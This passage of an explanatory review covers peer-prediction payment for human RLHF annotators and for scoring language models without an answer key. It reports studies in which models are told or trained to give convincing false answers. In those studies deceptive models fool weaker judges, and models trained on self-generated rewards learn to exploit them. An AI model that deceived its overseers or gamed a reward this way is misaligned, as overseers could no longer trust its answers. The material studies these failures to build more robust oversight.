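People who passed the tests did better on the rest of the work, so golden questions seem useful for deciding whose labels to keep. It is less clear that they work better than the ordinary tests. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was 11 points with golden questions and 7 with instructions, but with so few people and comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance.

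The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it and there was no flat-pay group. The table sorts people by how well they did. All the comparisons had fairly clear answers, which real labeling work often lacks.

Workers may learn to recognise golden questions if a company reuses a small set, so Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred. If a reward model chooses the questions and has already learned to prefer long answers, it may choose pairs in which the longer answer won, because it is most certain about those. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would then pass.

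### When annotators disagree about values

Two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive without either making a mistake. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to check annotators depends on why the developer is asking them. Annotators may be applying the developer's standards to new cases, giving evidence about facts or public opinion, or deciding the matter as representatives of the public.

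If annotators are applying the developer's policy, the developer can check their labels against its own answers. Agreement between annotators is also a reasonable check for this work and for questions of fact. But Coyne argues, on philosophical rather than experimental grounds, that agreement is an inappropriate check when the purpose is to learn how opinion is divided or to let a representative group decide.

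Paying for agreement would make such surveys worse. In the three-answer example, an annotator who ranks answers in the opposite order to everyone else loses 33 cents per comparison by being honest and gains 33 cents by hiding their real ranking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may fail for polarised subjects such as politics, and think it is better suited to judging the quality of chatbot answers. The truth serums are meant to protect minority opinions, but they give people no reason to be honest if they already know how few others share their politics.

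Rewording a question can make its answer checkable. Coyne contrasts asking whether an output is offensive with asking whether most people would find it offensive. A developer can check the answer to the second question by surveying a random sample of people about a few of the items. The developer could then ask annotators to predict the share of people who would be offended, and use a scoring rule to pay them for accuracy. If the developer wants to know people's own values, a fixed fee and a representative sample look safer than any payment for agreement.

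### Asking a chatbot for the answer

Annotators can also agree because they asked the same chatbot. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent had noticed it, which suggests that newer researchers miss some of it.

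Estimates of how many workers do this are rougher. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 study that put the figure at 30 to 40 per cent for writing tasks, and a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using chatbots for open-ended questions. Both figures are for written answers. Workers who only click on the better of two answers would save less typing by using a chatbot, but they also leave no text that might reveal they used one.

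Of the researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 32 per cent named very similar answers from different workers as a sign of it. A peer-based payment would reward that similarity, because two workers who copy the same chatbot will agree almost every time. The chatbot's answer is also often right, unlike one based on length, so a supervisor has less reason to suspect anything.

Agreement statistics are unlikely to expose them either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared chatbots, the original human coders and 165 crowdworkers on labelling tasks from published studies. Chatbots agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another, and crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A crowdworker who copied a chatbot could therefore get a higher agreement score than one who answered honestly.

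Copying a chatbot's answers may do little harm if the task is only to sort texts correctly, although the developer could have bought those answers more cheaply from the chatbot. Copying matters more when the purpose is to find out what people think or to correct a chatbot's mistakes. Easy golden questions will not catch it, because a worker who copies a chatbot that gets 95 per cent of them right will pass a two-question test nine times in ten. A developer would do better to include questions that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right, though it would have to keep replacing them as chatbots improve.

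### Labellers who want to steer the model

Some labellers may care what the chatbot learns, for example because they want it to favour a political cause. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for combining the preferences of different labellers are open to manipulation. For one of them, a single labeller who misreports their preferences can in the worst case make the trained model almost useless to labellers as a group. The proof doesn't show how much damage one person could do in a typical project.

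Small payments do little to deter labellers from deliberately misreporting their opinions. Where careful annotators average 20 cents per comparison, someone who reports the opposite of their real opinion expects to lose 20 cents per comparison. But a labeller who does this on only one comparison in twenty gives up an average of 2 cents per comparison. If enough labellers misreport for the same cause, they may lose nothing, because their reports match.

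Payment has even less influence when the feedback comes from a chatbot's ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and golden questions are not feasible with anonymous users. It therefore estimates the quality of their feedback and gives more weight to the better feedback.

### Choosing a payment for the task

Spot checks suit work where an expert can establish the right answer at a reasonable cost, such as checking a fact or applying a written policy. The company can also choose checks that expose shortcuts. For example, if the longer answer is worse in half of the checked pairs, an annotator who always picks the longer answer will get half of them wrong.

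Peer-based payment is most promising for questions on which careful people usually agree but expert judgement is scarce, such as which of two explanations is clearer. Even there, a company would need some checked pairs in which the better answer is shorter or less confident. No published trial appears to have tested whether people who compare chatbot answers do better under peer-based payment than on an hourly wage with the same number of checks.

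People who flag harmful text usually apply a written policy, which favours spot checks, but they must also be able to stop under the payment scheme. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of risk warnings for such work, workers and some task designers favoured partial payment for unfinished tasks. A rule that needs several reports from each person before it can calculate their pay would push people to keep reading harmful text.

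## Peer prediction as a training signal for AI models

Peer-based rules can also score language models instead of human labellers. The payment is then either a score used to compare the models or a reward that the models are trained to increase. Developers want such rewards because models increasingly do work that people struggle to check, and a strong model can learn to convince a weaker judge without being right.

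### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a rule that Schoenebeck and Yu had designed for three participants. It relies on the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any piece of text. Several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be very small, is used to score each answer in four steps:

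1. The organiser picks one answer as the source, which earns the score, and another model's answer as the target.
2. The expert reads the question, along with three earlier questions and the target model's answers to them. The organiser records the probability it gives to the exact wording of the target answer.
3. The expert repeats this after also reading the source model's answers to all four questions.
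4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The source's score is log P(target | source) − log P(target), added up over all targets and experts. Suppose the expert first gives the target answer a probability of 20 per cent. If the source's answer raises that to 60 per cent, the source scores ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10. If a misleading answer lowers it to 10 per cent, the source scores ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69. If every model gave one fixed answer to everything, a good expert could predict the target without seeing the source's answer, and all the scores would be zero.

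### Undoing training in deception

Qiu and colleagues tested the score on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They had the correct answers but used them only to check the results. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They told one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many.

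The researchers first lowered a model's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to make it more likely to write the high-scoring kind. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than using scores from a model that judged the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

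A tiny model therefore helped to repair a much larger one without an answer key. But three of the four participants were honest copies of Llama, so the high-scoring answers came from a mostly honest group. A developer whose models had all learned to deceive would not have such a group. The same training made little difference to an undamaged Llama, so the result shows recovery from deception rather than new ability.

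Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method is robust even when training optimizes strongly for the score. This experiment was a mild test of that, because they collected and scored the pairs before training. Training therefore couldn't produce new kinds of answer and reinforce the ones that fooled the expert. A harder test would score new answers throughout training.

### Small experts against larger judges

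The researchers also used peer prediction scores to tell honest answers from deceptive ones, without training any model. They compared this with a judge model that marked each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's marks were worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

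They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, so a witness adds little. A weak juror depends on the witness, so good testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage.

The pattern is less consistent in the detailed results. In comparisons between honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models used. The lowest figure came from an expert with 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter expert from the same family did well with every participant, including some much smaller than itself.

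Telling right answers from wrong ones was harder. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135bn | 0.36bn | 0.5bn | 1bn | 3bn | 7bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

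All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is scored only as correct or incorrect. The negative correlation for the largest expert is more worrying, because a developer who trained on the answers that scored higher with that expert would tend to favour wrong ones. When the researchers averaged the results by subject, peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). They advise testing several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one. The method therefore still needs some trusted answers, though far fewer than ordinary training does.

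Answers might score well just for being similar, whether or not they are true. To check this, the researchers used models from different families in one test and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models in another. The advantage of small experts remained. It also appeared with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

Peer prediction scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones when the expert had 7 billion parameters and at least half of the four participants were deceptive. Results were better with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, but still mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. These tests may understate the risk, because the deceptive models were told to lie but had not agreed on a shared lie.

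### What the proofs assume

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They assume that all participants and experts share a common prior. The proof also covers the experts' honesty, because the full rule rewards their probabilities with a logarithmic scoring rule, though the experiments left this reward out. They call a model honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. As with other peer-based rules, participants can get the same reward if they all relabel their answers consistently.

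Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. A second theorem therefore allows the priors to differ, as long as they are drawn independently from the same population and the differences between them are bounded. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium.

The theorem requires (16B/ε) × ln(B/ε + K/δ) participants and the same number of experts, where B measures how much beliefs can vary, ε is the largest gain from lying that the organiser will accept, K is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four possible answers, taking B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives 160 × ln 90, or about 720 participants and 720 experts. Free-form text has vastly more possible answers and needs far more of both. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem did not guarantee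 its success, which is evidence about those models. Adding participants or experts generally improved the scores, as the theorem suggests.

### Other ways to train without an answer key

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that scores models over several tasks. One model answers questions, and three others label each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of labellers, the organiser splits the questions into two batches. In each batch, it multiplies the number of answers that both called correct by the number that both called incorrect, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The reward is the product of the two batches' results.

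Suppose each batch has four answers, and two honest labellers agree that two are correct and two are not. Each batch gives 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the reward is 4 × 4 = 16. If both label everything correct, each batch gives 4 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so the reward is 0. But if one labels honestly and the other reverses all its labels, each batch gives 0 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4, and the reward is again (−4) × (−4) = 16. A model can therefore switch to systematic lying on its own without losing any reward. To prevent this, the method starts the models near honesty and keeps them there.

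The method adjusted only how likely the models were to give each answer, over ten rounds, and left their parameters unchanged. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the labellers' majority vote was right 87 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 71 and 60 per cent. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy rose from 18 to 23 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Much of the gain on ARC-Challenge came from two weaker models catching up with the strongest, which improved only from 83 to 85 per cent.

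*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea within a single model. Its method searches for a set of labels where the model can predict each label from all the others. It maximises the sum of log P(label | all other labels) minus a penalty for contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A.

Training on these labels gave 91 per cent accuracy in judging whether claims were true, against 92 per cent for training on the correct labels. It gave 68 per cent accuracy in choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, against 65.5 per cent for training on ordinary human labels. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

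They report that without the penalty for contradictions, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label, which is the uninformative equilibrium again. The method also did no better than guessing when they invented a taste for poems that mention the sun and tested whether it could identify which poem they preferred. The method can bring out only ideas that already stand out to the model.

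That becomes dangerous when something other than truth stands out more. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods, including a similar one that needs less computation. When they asked whether political statements were accurate, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem also caused errors. No method was reliable, and combining several helped only partly. Graders who judge essays by length make the same kind of error, but teachers know to check for length, while AI developers may not know which feature to check for.

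### What training does with the payment

Training a model with peer prediction doesn't require it to understand the formula or trust anyone, because training makes whatever earned more reward more likely. In the human experiments, participants in Pittsburgh misreported more when they saw the full payment figures, and most truth-serum studies relied on people believing an assurance. That assurance may explain much of the success with people, but it doesn't help with models, so any incentive for honesty has to come from the formula alone.

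A model can also learn to give answers that earn the reward without being right, much as many candy players settled on a blanket answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answers each question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. This is output agreement between copies of one model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes the model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give. A model that answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and makes one particular mistake the other 60 per cent will learn to make that mistake every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that long training on rewards a model generates for itself can teach it to exploit the reward while its real performance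 collapses.

Copies of one model are more exposed to this than people are. People have to coordinate to change strategy together, as the candy players did by watching one another. When a model is scored against itself, training changes all its copies at once, and an equilibrium doesn't protect against simultaneous changes.

Even so, training on agreement sometimes works. Rahman and colleagues found that it improved Qwen models on mathematics and science, where they already had strong relevant training, but did not improve Llama models. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes, from theory, that a model can improve this way if its starting beliefs approximate the truth well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in the reward follow a common pattern across many questions. Errors without a common pattern can largely cancel out during training,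 but errors that all push the model in the same direction will teach it something false.

### When learning leads to honesty

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* examines mathematically whether simple learners would learn to report honestly under a rule that uses several tasks. Two learners receive yes-or-no signals in each round, and in this version of the rule, a learner loses a point for matching the other's previous report. Each chooses among four strategies: reporting its signal honestly, reporting the opposite, always reporting "yes" and always reporting "no".

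Economists often assume only that a learner has "no regret", which means that in the long run it does about as well as it would have with its best single strategy. The first result is discouraging because it shows that, for any rule that looks back over a fixed number of rounds, some no-regret learners never become honest. They could, for example, follow a fixed sequence of reports that ignores their signals.

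In the second result, learners compare the total each strategy would have earned so far and increasingly favour whichever is ahead. They end up either both honest or both reporting the opposite. A constant answer can't get ahead because a point gained in one round is lost in the next, so its total never goes above one point. In the candy game, honesty earns 0.125 points a round against an honest partner, or about 100 points after 800 rounds. Once both learners lean towards honesty, each increases the points the other earns by being honest.

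The same is true once both lean towards lying, so their starting point matters. A language model that already tends to tell the truth would probably start on the honest side. But the proof covers only four strategies, while a language model can base its answer on length, tone or anything else it notices. After a reader found a gap in the original proof, the revised version added a condition on how quickly learners settle on the leading strategy. It also notes that the published simulations used signals that broke the theorem's assumptions, so they don't confirm it.

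### Models that make the same mistakes

Peer-based rewards work best when models agree because their answers are correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that the labelling models' judgements are independent given the true answer, because the models run separately. But these models may still have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on a test with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike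 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Later studies also found correlated errors across models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with what the paper says is a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.59), or fewer than two, independent estimates.

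Voting can't fix errors that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 91 per cent, even though on 98 per cent of questions at least one model was right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) does find that agreement between models can beat a reward model trained to check reasoning step by step, but it also describes errors on which all the models agree, which no measure of agreement can detect.

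Choosing different kinds of model may help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge pairs of answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two versions of Gemini (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker one with public parameters. Using several companies' best models therefore adds less independence than it seems to. A weaker model of another kind may be a more useful peer if it is accurate enough.

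### Predicting other models and telling the truth

The score can reward a wrong answer when the source and the target share an error. In the example at the start of this section, the honest source scored 1.10 because it helped the expert predict an honest target. If the target's honest answer is a common mistake, a source that repeats the mistake may score 1.10, and one that gives the right answer may score −0.69.

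Shortcuts can earn more than honest judgement, as they did for graders who judged essays by length. If two models each judge yes-or-no questions correctly four times in five, they earn an average score of 0.07 with an ideal expert. If both instead follow the same irrelevant cue and answer "yes" half the time, they earn 0.69. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but copies of a model trained together could all switch to the cue. Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a model has no information beyond its own answer.

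They argue that a better-informed model can still score well among mistaken peers, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. That is plausible, but predicting others' mistakes is a different skill from solving the problem. A correct answer that also describes the usual mistake could score higher than the correct answer alone, because it tells the expert more about what the other models will say.

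A peer-based reward is therefore better suited to stopping a model from withholding correct answers than to correcting its errors. The repaired Llama illustrates the first use, since the honest copies could already give many of the answers that the damaged one had learned to withhold. To correct an error that most models share, a developer needs information from outside the group, such as an experiment, a computer-checked proof or an expert's answer. Questions on which models agree with high confidence are worth including in these checks, because a peer-based score can't reveal when they are all wrong.
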